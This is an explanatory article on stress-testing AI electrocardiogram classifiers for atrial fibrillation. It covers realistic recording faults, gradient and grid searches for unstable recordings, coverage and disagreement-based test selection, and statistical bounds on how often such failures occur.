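*Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2025) targets a network that detects a weak left ventricle in children with congenital heart disease. The search uses a pretrained encoder and decoder. The encoder converts the ECG into a shorter list of numbers, PGD changes those numbers, and the decoder turns them back into an ECG. According to the paper, changing the raw voltages often produces waveforms that no heart would generate, whereas the decoder has learned to produce plausible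 ones.

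## How does the search change when only realistic disturbances are allowed?

Engineers often object that a gradient search finds disturbances that no clinic will record. The search changes each of 9,000 samples separately, according to the sign of the network's gradient, and muscle activity, cables and loose electrodes don't produce disturbances that follow this pattern. One experiment with real equipment gives this objection some support. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) designed altered signals to fool a network that classifies heartbeats. In computer tests, up to 65.4% of the signals changed the network's classification. When they injected such signals at the sensor, only 3 to 5 of 40 attempts succeeded.

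The usual reply is that ordinary recording faults also move the score, and that they can be much larger than 10 microvolts without changing the diagnosis. Breathing can make the whole tracing drift up and down by 300 microvolts. On paper that is 3 millimetres, which anyone can see, but a cardiologist reads the beats and ignores the drift. The linear example from earlier, with 3,000 samples and an average weight of 0.00026 per microvolt, shows what such a drift can do. If the signs of the weights have nothing to do with the drift, a slow wave of 300 microvolts typically shifts the log-odds by

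$$0.00026 \times 300 \times \sqrt{3000/2} \approx 3.0.$$

That is enough to raise a probability of 0.02 to about 0.3. Starting the wave half a cycle later reverses the effect, so a tester can always choose a starting point that raises the probability. The worst 10-microvolt disturbance shifted the same log-odds by 7.8, so a deliberate search is still far more efficient, but testing drift doesn't require knowing the weights. Drift should affect a real network less than this example, because most software filters out slow drift before the network receives the signal.

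### Nine faults and their limits

A realistic search replaces the cap on each sample with a list of faults and a limit on the severity of each. For a recording *x*(*t*), with *t* in seconds, the usual models are these:

| Fault | How a tester models it | Where it stops being harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline wander | Add a slow wave, *A* sin(2π*ft* + φ), with *f* up to about 0.5 hertz | The tracing leaves the recorder's range |
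| Muscle noise | Add random or recorded noise of a chosen strength | The noise buries the P waves or fibrillatory waves |
| Motion artefact | Add a stretch of recorded motion noise | A bump looks like an extra QRS complex |
| Electrode movement | Add recorded electrode noise, or set a lead to zero | The lead with the clearest atrial waves is gone |
| Gain | Multiply every sample by the same number | Peaks hit the recorder's limit, or rounding erases small waves |
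| Filtering | Move the filter's frequency limits | The filter flattens the atrial waves |
| Resampling | Convert to another sampling rate and back | Too few samples remain to draw a P wave |
| Window start | Begin reading *s* seconds later | Enough AF enters or leaves the window to change the correct label |
| Stretching | Read *x*(*at*) instead of *x*(*t*), with *a* close to 1 | Heart rate and wave durations change noticeably |

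Stretching needs the most care. Slowing a recording by 2% lowers the heart rate from 75 to 73.5 beats a minute. Every R-R interval grows by the same 2%, so the rhythm is as regular as before and the AF diagnosis doesn't change. A stretch that varies along the recording makes a regular rhythm irregular, so the diagnosis may no longer hold. The acceptable amount of stretch also depends on the diagnosis. A 4% stretch lengthens a QRS complex from 118 to 123 milliseconds, past the 120 at which doctors call it wide, but this doesn't affect the diagnosis of AF.

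A resampling mistake can stretch a recording. The 2017 recordings contain almost nothing above 40 hertz, so slightly more than 80 samples a second would preserve them, and converting from 300 to 250 and back loses very little. But if a developer passes a 300-sample-per-second file to software that expects 250 without converting it, every interval grows by 20% and a heart rate of 72 appears as 60.

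Ono and colleagues place motion noise between 1 and 10 hertz and warn that software may mistake it for QRS complexes. A false beat splits one R-R interval into two shorter ones, which makes a regular rhythm look irregular. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that first locates the R peaks and then classifies each beat. They inserted false peaks into wide gaps between true beats, and the system labelled 63.4% of the false peaks as abnormal beats.

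Researchers usually state the strength of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, which is ten times the logarithm of the signal's power divided by the noise's power. This ratio is a poor guide to how noise affects a P wave, because the tall QRS complexes supply most of the signal's power. If a recording's standard deviation is 200 microvolts, the noise has a standard deviation of about 13 microvolts at 24 decibels, 63 at 10 decibels and 100 at 6 decibels. Li and colleagues show an example at 6 decibels in which the noise obscures the P and T waves but leaves the QRS complexes recognisable, so lower confidence about AF at that level is not necessarily a flaw in the network.

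Readers also disagree more as recording quality falls. *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation* reports on a screening programme in which 2,141 people aged 65 or over made 162,515 recordings with a handheld device. Two cardiologists independently reviewed 1,843 recordings with signs of possible AF. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.58, and it was lower for poorer recordings. Agreement on recordings without such signs was presumably higher.

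A tester can limit the severity of the disturbances before the search begins, instead of asking cardiologists about the worst cases afterwards. A fault model has only a few settings, so cardiologists can read some strips at increasing severity, and the tester can set the limit at the last level before their diagnosis changes. The limit should differ between recordings because P waves differ in size.

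Unlike a loose electrode, which adds noise, a misplaced electrode records the heart from a different angle and changes the shape of every wave. Nobody can calculate this change from the original single-lead recording alone, so testing it requires a second recording of the same patient.

### Searching over a few numbers

Let θ be the numbers that describe a fault, such as its size and timing. The sensitivity *S* is now the largest change in AF probability over the allowed values of θ.

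When two numbers describe the disturbance, a tester can scan a grid of their values. Twenty values of each give 400 combinations. The tester runs the network once on each and plots the results as a map, with one number on each horizontal axis and the AF probability as the height. The scan time grows quickly as more numbers are added. Five numbers with 20 values each give 3.2 million combinations, which take 53 minutes per recording at 1,000 runs a second, and ten numbers would take more than 300 years.

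Beyond three or four numbers, the tester therefore has to optimise. The slope of the log-odds *z* with respect to one setting is a sum over all the samples of the disturbed recording *x*′:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta_j}=\sum_i \frac{\partial z}{\partial x'_i}\,\frac{\partial x'_i}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

Backpropagation computes the first factor. For the amplitude of baseline wander, the second factor is the height at sample *i* of a wave with amplitude 1. The sum combines 9,000 slopes into one, and positive and negative slopes largely cancel, as they do for random noise.

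Searching over only a few settings also helps a tester who cannot see the network's weights. Estimating the slopes for five settings takes 10 runs of the network, compared with 18,000 for the 9,000 separate samples in a 30-second recording. Random starting points are also more useful than in a per-sample search, because a few thousand of them cover five dimensions fairly well but barely cover 9,000.

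### An illustration with two settings

The numbers in this example are invented. A network reads 10 seconds from a 30-second recording of a normal rhythm and returns an AF probability of 0.03. The tester adds a 0.2-hertz wander that rises from zero at the start of the window, and varies its amplitude and the moment at which the window starts:

| Wander amplitude (microvolts) | Original start | 0.1 s later | 0.2 s later | 0.3 s later | 0.4 s later |
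|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

Varying the wander alone raises the probability to at most 0.07, and varying the start alone raises it to at most 0.05, so a tester who tried each fault separately would call the recording stable. Varying both together raises it to 0.94, so *S* is at least 0.91. The tester would next repeat the scan in finer steps around the high values. If the high values form a patch without gaps, the patch is a flat slice through a sensitive region. A cardiologist then confirms that the strip still shows a normal rhythm with 300 microvolts of wander and a start 0.2 seconds later.

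The map also shows how many of the combinations cause a false alarm, which a worst-case search cannot. The probability exceeds 0.5 in 5 of the 25. The combinations are not equally common in practice, so to estimate the false alarm rate for recordings made under these conditions, the developer would have to weight them by how often each amplitude occurs on the device. With equal weights, the rate would be one in five.

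Shifting the window start in steps of 0.1 seconds may be too coarse. If a network halves the length of its internal lists four times, a delay of 16 samples moves the values after the fourth halving along by one place, apart from effects at the ends. But a delay of 1 to 15 samples changes the values, because the network combines different samples. The scan should therefore include delays in steps of one sample.

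### Tests that need no new label

The tester only needs to know that the disturbance doesn't change the correct diagnosis, not what that diagnosis is. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They check a relation between two outputs instead of checking each output against a right answer. This method lets a developer use every unlabelled recording that a device has collected.

One simple test is to change the sign of every sample, which turns the recording upside down, like some in the 2017 collection. This imitates a customer swapping hands, so the AF probability should barely change. For other faults, the developer has to choose a tolerance in advance, such as a change of 0.1 in the probability.

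A bad network can pass these tests. One that returned 0.03 for every input would pass them all, and so would one that confidently missed the same AF recordings every time. Some tests also check nothing, because earlier processing cancels the disturbance. If the software standardises each recording, doubling the gain leaves the network's input unchanged. A slow drift also disappears if a filter follows it. Adding the drift before the filter tests the whole product, while adding it afterwards tests only the network, so a result is hard to interpret unless the developer states where the drift was added.

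### How noise affects average accuracy

Most published tests of realistic faults compare average accuracy with and without them. An early example is *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* (2021), in which Venton, Harris and colleagues took 2,678 recordings (976 with AF, 918 normal and 784 with a lowered ST segment) and filtered out as much of the existing noise as they could. They then added noise that other researchers had recorded from people: baseline wander, electrode movement, motion artefact, and a mixture of the three. They scaled the mixture to between 5 and 10 decibels. Their network had learned to recognise photographs, so they converted each ECG into a picture, either of its frequencies over time or of the shape of its waves, and retrained only the last layer.

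On clean recordings, the networks had an F1 score of 0.79 with frequency pictures and 0.70 with shape pictures. Networks trained on clean recordings scored up to 0.18 lower on noisy ones, although wander alone lowered their scores by less than 0.04. The unfamiliar noise lowered scores most for normal recordings. Networks trained on noisy recordings scored less than 0.05 lower on clean ones. Venton and colleagues concluded that developers who don't know how future recordings will be filtered should train on noisy data.

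Noise at 5 to 10 decibels can hide many P waves if it is spread over a wide range of frequencies, so part of the loss may be due to missing evidence. The network design is also dated, and two studies from 2026 tested newer ones.

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared ten networks under three faults, adding each after the usual filtering and rescaling. For poor electrode contact, they added independent random noise with a standard deviation 0.2 times that of the lead. For breathing, they added a 0.2-hertz wave to all twelve leads, with an amplitude equal to the lead's standard deviation. For a disconnected electrode, they set two random leads to zero. If the standard deviation is 200 microvolts, the noise is 40 microvolts and the wave 200. One of their test collections, CPSC2018, has nine labels, including AF. The table gives the average F1 over those labels, out of 100, for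 four of the networks:

| Network | Clean | Noise | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet1D, a standard convolutional network | 64.64 | 63.57 | 28.57 |
| Transformer1D, which can compare distant parts of a recording directly | 62.48 | 62.63 | 50.16 |
| ECGFounder, pretrained on over ten million recordings | 77.45 | 69.58 | 71.52 |
| TRACE, with separate internal values for different kinds of disease | 64.51 | 62.06 | 42.03 |

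No network was the most robust to every disturbance. ECGFounder lost the least to drift but the most to noise. With the two leads missing, ResNet1D lost 13 points and TRACE lost 9. Jia and colleagues caution that the normal filter removes everything below 0.5 hertz, so the large losses to drift show what happens if drift reaches the network because that filter is missing or wrongly set.

The scores of ResNet1D networks trained with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.5 points on clean recordings and 7.1 points under drift. Networks that score similarly on clean recordings can therefore respond very differently to a fault that was absent from their training data.

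Li and colleagues tested *DeepArrhythmia*, which combines a language model with tools that measure the ECG, on 5,374 beats. Its overall F1 was 0.848 on clean signals and 0.820 with random noise at 6 decibels. With baseline wander at the same level it was 0.843, because a filter removes most of the wander. In every test, they kept the R peaks at their clean positions to separate the effect of signal quality from mistakes in finding beats. This is sensible for labelling single beats, but the positions of the R peaks are the most important evidence for AF, so an AF test should locate them from the noisy signal, errors included.

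### When the average hides the damage

The change in average accuracy does not measure how unstable the probability is for single recordings. Accuracy can fall by ten points without a single corner case, because classifications near the threshold can change while *S* stays tiny. Accuracy can also stay the same while many classifications change, if the disturbance corrects as many errors as it introduces.

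The clearest example is a benign process, watermarking. *ECGGuard* hides identifying signals, called watermarks, in ECG recordings. During training, a safeguard penalises watermarks that change the output of a heartbeat classifier. *ECGGuard* also reports a version trained without this safeguard, and so without any reference to the classifier. Its watermarks reduced the share of ventricular beats (abnormal beats that start in the heart's lower chambers) that the classifier recognised from 84.9% to 49.9%. The classifier's overall accuracy still rose from 89.1% to 90.0%, because the watermarks made it call more beats of every kind normal, and 89% of the test beats were normal.

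The watermark's designers were not looking for the classifier's weaknesses, so this result answers the objection that only a deliberate attack does harm. An older watermarking method of about the same strength, which involves no neural network, lowered the share even further, to 33.1%. However, a reader could see these disturbances. They were a little over a quarter of the signal's size, which would be about 55 microvolts for a signal with a standard deviation of 200 microvolts. With models that *ECGGuard* retrained for a watermark about a fifth as large, the share was 85.1%, though the safeguard may be part of the reason.

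With the safeguard, the classifier that guided it lost only 1.6 percentage points. Across nine pairings of a watermarking model with a separately trained classifier, the average loss was 10.3 points and the largest was 34.9. A developer who shows that a processing step is harmless to one network therefore has to check it again after retraining.

Li and colleagues counted how many individual classifications changed, which is unusual. They took 867 abnormal beats that came first or last in a 10-second window and classified each again in a window centred on it. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 69.4%. In total, 131 beats changed from wrong to right and 54 from right to wrong, so at least 21% of the classifications changed. They attribute the weaker results at the edges to missing context, which fits the 131 corrections but not the 54 new errors. This is not a small disturbance, because moving the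 window by up to 5 seconds replaces as much as half of its contents, and the labels are for single beats rather than AF. The same count could be made just as easily for AF and a delay of a few samples.

To measure instability, a study would have to report how much the AF probability changed for each recording, including the number of recordings that changed by more than 0.5 and the largest change. The noise studies above report averages, which show which faults are worth searching but not which recordings are corner cases.

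### The same patient a few minutes later

The most realistic disturbance is a second recording of the same person. It includes every ordinary fault at its natural strength, even those nobody knows how to model. *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk* tested a commercial ECG machine this way. The machine's software sorts people into four levels of AF risk, so it predicts AF rather than detecting it in the recording.

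Agreement between repeated recordings, with larger differences counting more heavily, was 0.72 within 4 minutes and 0.47 over 15 minutes, where 1 is perfect. The researchers counted results as inconsistent only if they differed by more than one level, which happened for 5% of participants within 4 minutes and 13% over 15 minutes. This standard is reasonable because a tiny change can move a score near a boundary by one level, whereas a two-level change has to cross the entire level in between.

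Moving the chest electrodes up or down led to more jumps of two or three levels, as did moving the left leg electrode to the torso. Added noise and other placements of the limb electrodes on the torso did not. For this product, electrode position mattered more than the noise that most computer tests imitate, so a developer who tested only with added noise would have missed the more important fault.

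A person's long-term risk of AF hardly changes in 15 minutes, so the jumps in the network's AF probability are a problem for anyone who acts on a single result. But they don't prove that the network has sensitive regions, because moving an electrode can change the ECG by hundreds of microvolts, and heart rate varies from minute to minute.

The test would be easier to interpret if it were applied to a detector. Suitable recordings exist from the screening programme for older people, whose participants made four a day for one to four weeks. The recordings are hours apart, so AF may have started or stopped between them, but a developer could compare only pairs in which the cardiologists saw the same rhythm.

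### Pulse signals from the wrist

A smartwatch's optical sensor shines light into the skin and measures how much returns, so a loose strap weakens the signal and a moving arm changes it. This signal, the photoplethysmogram (PPG), contains no P waves, so the main evidence of AF is the timing of the pulses. Rhythmic movement can change that timing by adding false pulses or hiding real ones. A tester can model poor contact by lowering the gain for part of the recording, and motion by adding a stretch of recorded arm movement to the signal.

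Unlike most ECG recorders, watches can use a motion sensor to detect disturbances. In the screening device that Alsuleman and colleagues propose, this sensor helps to exclude disturbed signals before the software looks for AF, typically in 30-second windows. The search should then cover only disturbances that pass this check, such as a slightly loose strap on a still arm. Their device is hypothetical and they report no measurements. Published figures on how much motion or skin contact changes the AF score of a single PPG recording are hard to find. A manufacturer could collect them by having volunteers wear two watches on the same arm, one tight and one loose, and comparing the two scores for each window.

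## Which recordings should a limited search start from, and what does finding nothing show?

A developer with a few hundred test recordings can search around all of them. Suppose one gradient calculation takes 10 milliseconds. The gradient search described earlier, with 20 steps from each of five starting points, then takes a second per recording, or 14 minutes for 853 recordings, a tenth of the labelled 2017 collection. A million unlabelled recordings from a device would take almost 12 days. Searches over realistic faults can be even slower. Scanning a grid of five settings, at 53 minutes per recording, would take a month for the 853 recordings. A tester who doesn't have that much time has to run a quick calculation on every recording and keep the slow search for the most promising ones.

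The steep toy network is useful for comparing such calculations because a tester can work out its sensitivity *S* exactly. Its log-odds rise from −4 to 4 as *d*, the beat irregularity minus the P-wave visibility, goes from 0 to 0.1. The allowed disturbances change *d* by up to 0.1. The table gives slopes in log-odds per unit of *d*. "Disagreement" is the difference in AF probability between this network and the gentler one, whose log-odds rise over a range of 0.5 in *d*.

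| *d* | AF probability | *S* | Slope at the input | Steepest slope within reach | Disagreement | Units switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 0.018 | 0.94 | 0 | 80 | 0.26 | 0 of 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.94 | 80 | 80 | 0.31 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| 0.70 | 0.982 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 |

A useful rule would rank the inputs at −0.01 and 0.01 first and the input at 0.70 last.

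### Uncertain scores

The cardiac software developer mentioned earlier picked extra recordings to label from those with uncertain scores, between about 0.1 and 0.9. He expects a mature network to score most of a million real recordings very close to 0 or 1, which leaves fairly few to label. He also expects people to find those few hard to label. Recordings in this range therefore tend to be ambiguous, but the network's probability is not necessarily unstable at them.

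This rule can miss corner cases. If a corner case is a recording with an *S* of at least 0.8, no recording scored between 0.2 and 0.8 can be one, because probabilities stay between 0 and 1. In the table, the most uncertain input has an *S* of only 0.48, while the two worst inputs score 0.018 and 0.039 and fall outside the band. The network classified the normal strip that Han and colleagues altered to read as AF with 99% confidence before the change, so a tester following this rule would have skipped it.

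Steepness makes the problem worse. In the steep toy network, the AF probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 only when *d* is between 0.023 and 0.077, an interval about 0.055 wide. In the gentler network, the corresponding interval is 0.275 wide. If recordings are spread evenly over *d*, the steep network gives a fifth as many uncertain scores. A developer who finds very few uncertain scores might therefore have either an excellent network or a dangerously steep one.

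Uncertain recordings are still the natural place to look for classifications that flip, but there is little evidence that inputs near the decision boundary also expose other faults. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, altered test images in ways meant to push them towards a boundary without changing the network's classification. Of 101 networks with deliberately planted faults, the altered images exposed 46 and the originals 44.

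### Steep slopes

The gradient can be used to estimate what a full search would find. If the slopes stay constant, the log-odds *z* can shift by at most the cap ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values, as in the weighted sum from earlier. Adding this shift to the original log-odds, or subtracting it, and converting the result to a probability gives an estimate of *S*. This takes one gradient calculation per recording, compared with a hundred for the full search.

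The tester has to use the slope of the log-odds. The slope of the probability shrinks as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so ranking recordings by it would largely repeat the ranking by uncertainty. The slope should also be measured per microvolt of the raw recording. If the software standardises each recording, a slope measured after standardisation leaves out the extra amplification that low-amplitude recordings receive.

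Even the correct slope misses the input at −0.01, where the gradient is zero. The remedy is to look for the steepest slope anywhere within the cap, which is a local Lipschitz constant:

$$L(x)=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_i\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}(x+\delta)\right|,\qquad |z(x+\delta)-z(x)|\le\varepsilon\,L(x).$$

For the input at −0.01, *L* is 160, because *z* changes by 80 per unit of irregularity and 80 per unit of P-wave visibility. If each measure can change by at most 0.05, the upper bound on the shift in log-odds is 160 × 0.05 = 8. The largest shift that can actually occur is 7.2.

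A tester can estimate *L* by calculating the gradient at several random points within the cap and keeping the largest. The estimate can be too low but not too high, so it is useful for ranking recordings but provides no guarantee. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) lists a refinement based on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate the highest likely flood from past floods. It extrapolates from the largest sampled gradients to the maximum within the cap.

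Random points work well in the toy network's two dimensions but poorly in 9,000, where a few steps of the search are a better guide. Running three steps on each of a million recordings, then a full search on the most promising tenth, takes 36 hours instead of 12 days. Rehman and Shafique's results on brain-signal networks give some support for this shortcut, because a single step fooled those networks almost as often as 20 steps did when the caps were small. The shortcut will still miss recordings on flat pieces.

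### Disagreement between networks

Another approach is to train several networks on the same task and keep the recordings on which they differ. This works very well in the toy example, where the steep and gentle networks differ most at the two worst inputs. They agree exactly at 0.05, where both return 0.5. The result depends on having a gentler network for comparison, since two equally steep networks with jumps in the same place would agree everywhere.

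The best-known testing tool of this kind goes further. *DeepXplore* (2017) starts with an input that all the networks place in the same class *c*, picks one network *j* at random, and alters the input by gradient steps to increase

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2f_n(x).$$

Here *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* gives to class *c*, *f*ₙ is the output of a hidden unit that no earlier test has switched on, and the λs weight the terms. The search pushes network *j* away from the class while keeping the others in it, and the last term steers each new test into a different part of the network. Without that term, according to *DeepXplore*, the search might keep finding the same fault in different forms.

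The tool's developers tested three networks on each of five collections, including photographs, driving scenes and malicious files. They allowed changes such as different lighting or small black rectangles. From 2,000 starting inputs per network, they found thousands of disagreements, averaging about one a second on a laptop. In one, a self-driving network that had correctly turned left steered into a guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

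A developer of AF software could train five copies from different random seeds and rank recordings by the spread of their AF log-odds. Ahuja and colleagues point out that disagreement does not show which network is wrong, but a tester who only wants starting points doesn't need to know that. A bigger problem is that copies trained on the same recordings may share a weakness. The image experiments by Crawford and colleagues suggest that quirks of single networks dominate at the smallest caps and shared patterns at larger ones. If the same holds for AF networks, comparing copies will reveal the quirks but miss many of the shared weaknesses. The formula also favors quirks, because its first term falls when a disturbance fools the other networks too.

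### Coverage and surprise

The last term of the formula comes from an idea in ordinary software testing, where programmers measure how much of the code their tests have run. That measure is useless for a network, because a single input can run all of its code. The developers of *DeepXplore* therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one input in the test set *T*:

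$$\text{coverage}(T)=\frac{\text{number of units with output above } t \text{ for some } x\in T}{\text{total number of units}}.$$

A tester can use this to choose starting points by keeping each recording that activates units that no earlier recording activated. In the toy network, with a threshold of zero, the clear AF case at *d* = 0.70 activates both units, so it reaches 100% coverage alone. It is also the only one of the four inputs with an *S* of zero. Real networks have many more units, but *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites an experiment in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all of a network's units, and reports that corner cases remain after coverage reaches 100%. Coverage also depends strongly on the threshold. With stricter settings, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered only 58% to 84% of the units in the three digit-recognition networks tested in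 *DeepXplore*.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, proposed stricter criteria modelled on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a standard for aviation software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. For a program that reports AF when the intervals are irregular and the P wave is small, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

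In the network version, a unit in one layer corresponds to the condition and a unit in the next layer to the decision. Under the strictest analogy, a pair of inputs covers the two units if both units switch between on and off while every other unit in the first unit's layer stays the same. If the toy network's AF verdict counts as the decision, the inputs at *d* = −0.01 and *d* = 0.09 form such a pair, because only the first hidden unit switches and the log-odds go from −4 to 3.2. These inputs lie on either side of the jump, so this criterion is more relevant to corner cases than neuron coverage is.

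The definition doesn't require the two inputs to be close together, though, and *d* = −0.8 would serve as well as −0.01. In one of their methods, Sun and colleagues deal with this by constructing the second input as close to the first as possible. A tester can't pick such pairs from a collection, because recordings of two people will differ in thousands of first-layer units at once. The criterion therefore helps with constructing disturbances, but not much with choosing recordings.

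Later experiments mostly suggest that coverage is a poor guide to faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, added a term to two gradient searches so that they activated more units. They produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks that read digits, photographs or driving scenes. Coverage had a strong positive correlation with the search's success in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and a negative correlation in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the images look less natural.

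In the earlier, more encouraging studies, the search for adversarial examples probably found the faults and the high coverage was incidental, according to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019). *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a consistent result from Yan and colleagues, who found that a search driven by coverage was less effective than projected gradient descent.

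These experiments tested coverage as a goal for altering inputs, and a rule for choosing among real recordings could in principle do better. Aghababaeyan and colleagues (2023) note in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* that researchers had mostly validated the coverage criteria on artificial inputs, which does not show that the criteria detect faults in natural ones.

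In their 2026 review, Kim and colleagues also criticize a newer measure, Neural Coverage, which adds up how much the units' outputs vary and how they vary together. Suppose one unit's outputs for two tests are 10 and −10, a variance of 100. Adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the added tests may be interesting borderline cases. The measure's inventors ignored tests that lower the score, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.4% below the highest.

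More broadly, they object that covering a network's behaviour and finding its faults are different aims. A test set of only borderline cases can reveal many faults and still have low coverage.

Surprise-based selection compares a recording with the training data instead of with earlier tests. The tester runs the network on the recording and measures how far its hidden values are from those of the training recordings. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a deviation as larger if the training values vary little in that direction. Ahuja and colleagues describe the advice to choose inputs that are surprising but still within the range the network should handle.

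For AF, this rule would favour recordings with uncommon rhythms and unusual noise. If sensitive regions arise where training recordings are scarce, the rule should find some of them. But it can also select unfamiliar rhythms whose scores are stable, and it can miss corner cases that look ordinary.

It still helps to vary the starting recordings, since a hundred near-identical ones will probably lead to the same weakness. Random selection may provide enough variety. Kim and colleagues sorted 10,000 images into 100 groups by the network's internal activity and took the most typical image from each. Test sets made by adding noise to those images produced activity about as similar to the full collection's as sets made from 100 randomly chosen images did.

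Most of this evidence comes from images, so a developer should check any rule on her own network before relying on it. She can run the full search on all 853 test recordings and count how many corner cases fall in each rule's top tenth. If there are 60 corner cases and the 85 steepest recordings include 30 of them, ranking by steepness finds half the cases by searching a tenth of the recordings, whereas a random tenth would contain about six.

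### From one case to a region

Once a search has found a corner case, the tester can sample around it, as Han and colleagues did, to see whether the neighbouring recordings fail too. The next task is to find out how far the failures extend. A tester can follow the boundary where the network's verdict changes. She first finds a point on it by repeated halving, as in the verdict-only search. If *g* is the gradient of the log-odds there and *v* is the direction she wants to explore, she removes the part of *v* that would change the log-odds:

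$$u=v-\frac{v\cdot g}{g\cdot g}\,g.$$

She takes a short step along *u*, corrects any drift with a small step along *g*, and repeats. In the toy network, the point with irregularity 0.55 and P-wave visibility 0.50 lies on the boundary, since *d* is 0.05 and the probability is 0.5. Raising only the irregularity by 0.1 would move the point off the boundary. The formula changes that step to an increase of 0.05 in both measurements, which keeps *d* at 0.05. Repeating this traces the diagonal line that separates the two verdicts.

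The sensitive region is the strip on both sides of that line, so the tester still has to measure *S* at points on the line and on either side of it. A real recording has 9,000 dimensions, so the boundary can be followed in 8,999 independent directions. Only a few of them mean anything to a cardiologist, such as a taller P wave, a stronger drift or a later window start. Tracing the boundary in those directions gives a usable result, for example that the network is unstable for this patient until the P wave reaches 60 microvolts.

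Two corner cases from different patients are harder to connect. Averaging their recordings would superimpose beats that don't line up, so the result would not be an ECG. A more practical approach is to group the cases by measurements that a cardiologist recognises: heart rate, variation in the R-R intervals, P-wave height, noise level, and where in the heartbeat the disturbance affects the network's output. For the last of these, the tester aligns the disturbances at the R peaks before comparing them.

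In an invented example, 24 of 30 corner cases have slow heart rates and P waves below 40 microvolts, compared with 40 of 800 stable recordings. This description is promising, but anyone who tries enough measurements will find one that fits 30 cases by chance. The tester should write the description down, select new recordings that match it, and run the search on them. If they are no more unstable than other recordings, the pattern was a coincidence.

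Botos, Hakkel and colleagues (2019) give an example of clinical descriptions, though they studied uncertain recordings rather than unstable ones. Two doctors examined recordings from the 2017 collection alongside a convolutional network's scores. All the confidently classified AF recordings had constantly changing R-R intervals, and most had a fast heart rate. The AF recordings classified with low confidence had much slower heart rates on average. The network classified some recordings with clear signs of AF but unusually regular R-R intervals as normal, with low confidence. The doctors said the main difficulty in the least certain recordings was strong noise and a shifting baseline that hid the P waves.

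### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a tester searches around *n* recordings, chosen at random and independent of each other, and finds no corner case. If the search would succeed on a share *p* of all such recordings, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

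The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. For a random tenth of the 2017 collection, an empty search gives these limits:

| Class | Recordings searched | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 853 | 0.35% |
| Normal rhythm | 508 | 0.59% |
| Other rhythm | 241 | 1.2% |
| AF | 76 | 3.9% |
| Too noisy | 28 | 10% |

Despite the low overall figure, the tester has learned little about AF. Up to about 1 in 26 AF recordings could be unstable, and each of those patients might have their diagnosis missed. Holding back a fifth of the data, as *Benchmarks of ResNet Architecture for Atrial Fibrillation Classification* (2018) did, gives about 152 AF recordings and lowers that limit to 2%. Lowering it to 0.35% would take about 850 AF recordings, more than the 758 in the whole labelled collection.

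The formula also assumes that the recordings are independent, but the cardiac developer warns that most clinical events often come from a small minority of patients. If 853 recordings came from only 200 people, and each person's recordings tended to pass or fail together, the limit would be closer to 1.5% than to 0.35%.

If a search starts only from the most promising recordings, its results can't be generalized to the rest. Suppose that 20,000 of a million recordings have uncertain scores. Finding nothing in 1,000 of those leaves the 980,000 confident recordings untested. Finding nothing in 1,000 random recordings from the confident group limits the rate there to 0.3%, which still allows about 2,900 corner cases. A sensible tester will therefore search some of the highest-ranked recordings to find failures and some random ones to measure how common failures are.

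The upper limit covers only the corner cases this search can find. If the search detects only 70% of the real ones, an upper limit of 0.35% becomes 0.5%. The tester can estimate the detection rate by running the search on recordings where a much longer search has already succeeded, or on a network with a planted fault. This check matters most when the search finds suspiciously few cases. Han and colleagues changed the network's classification for 74% of the correctly classified recordings in their test set. If a similar search on an ordinary AF network finds nothing in 853 recordings, a broken search is a more likely explanation than a stable network.

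The result of even a flawless search applies only to the devices, patient groups, range of disturbances and network version it covered. A low rate does not mean that no sensitive region exists, because one can lie around a kind of recording missing from the sample. According to Huang and colleagues, testing can find a counterexample or add to confidence, but only verification comes with a guarantee.

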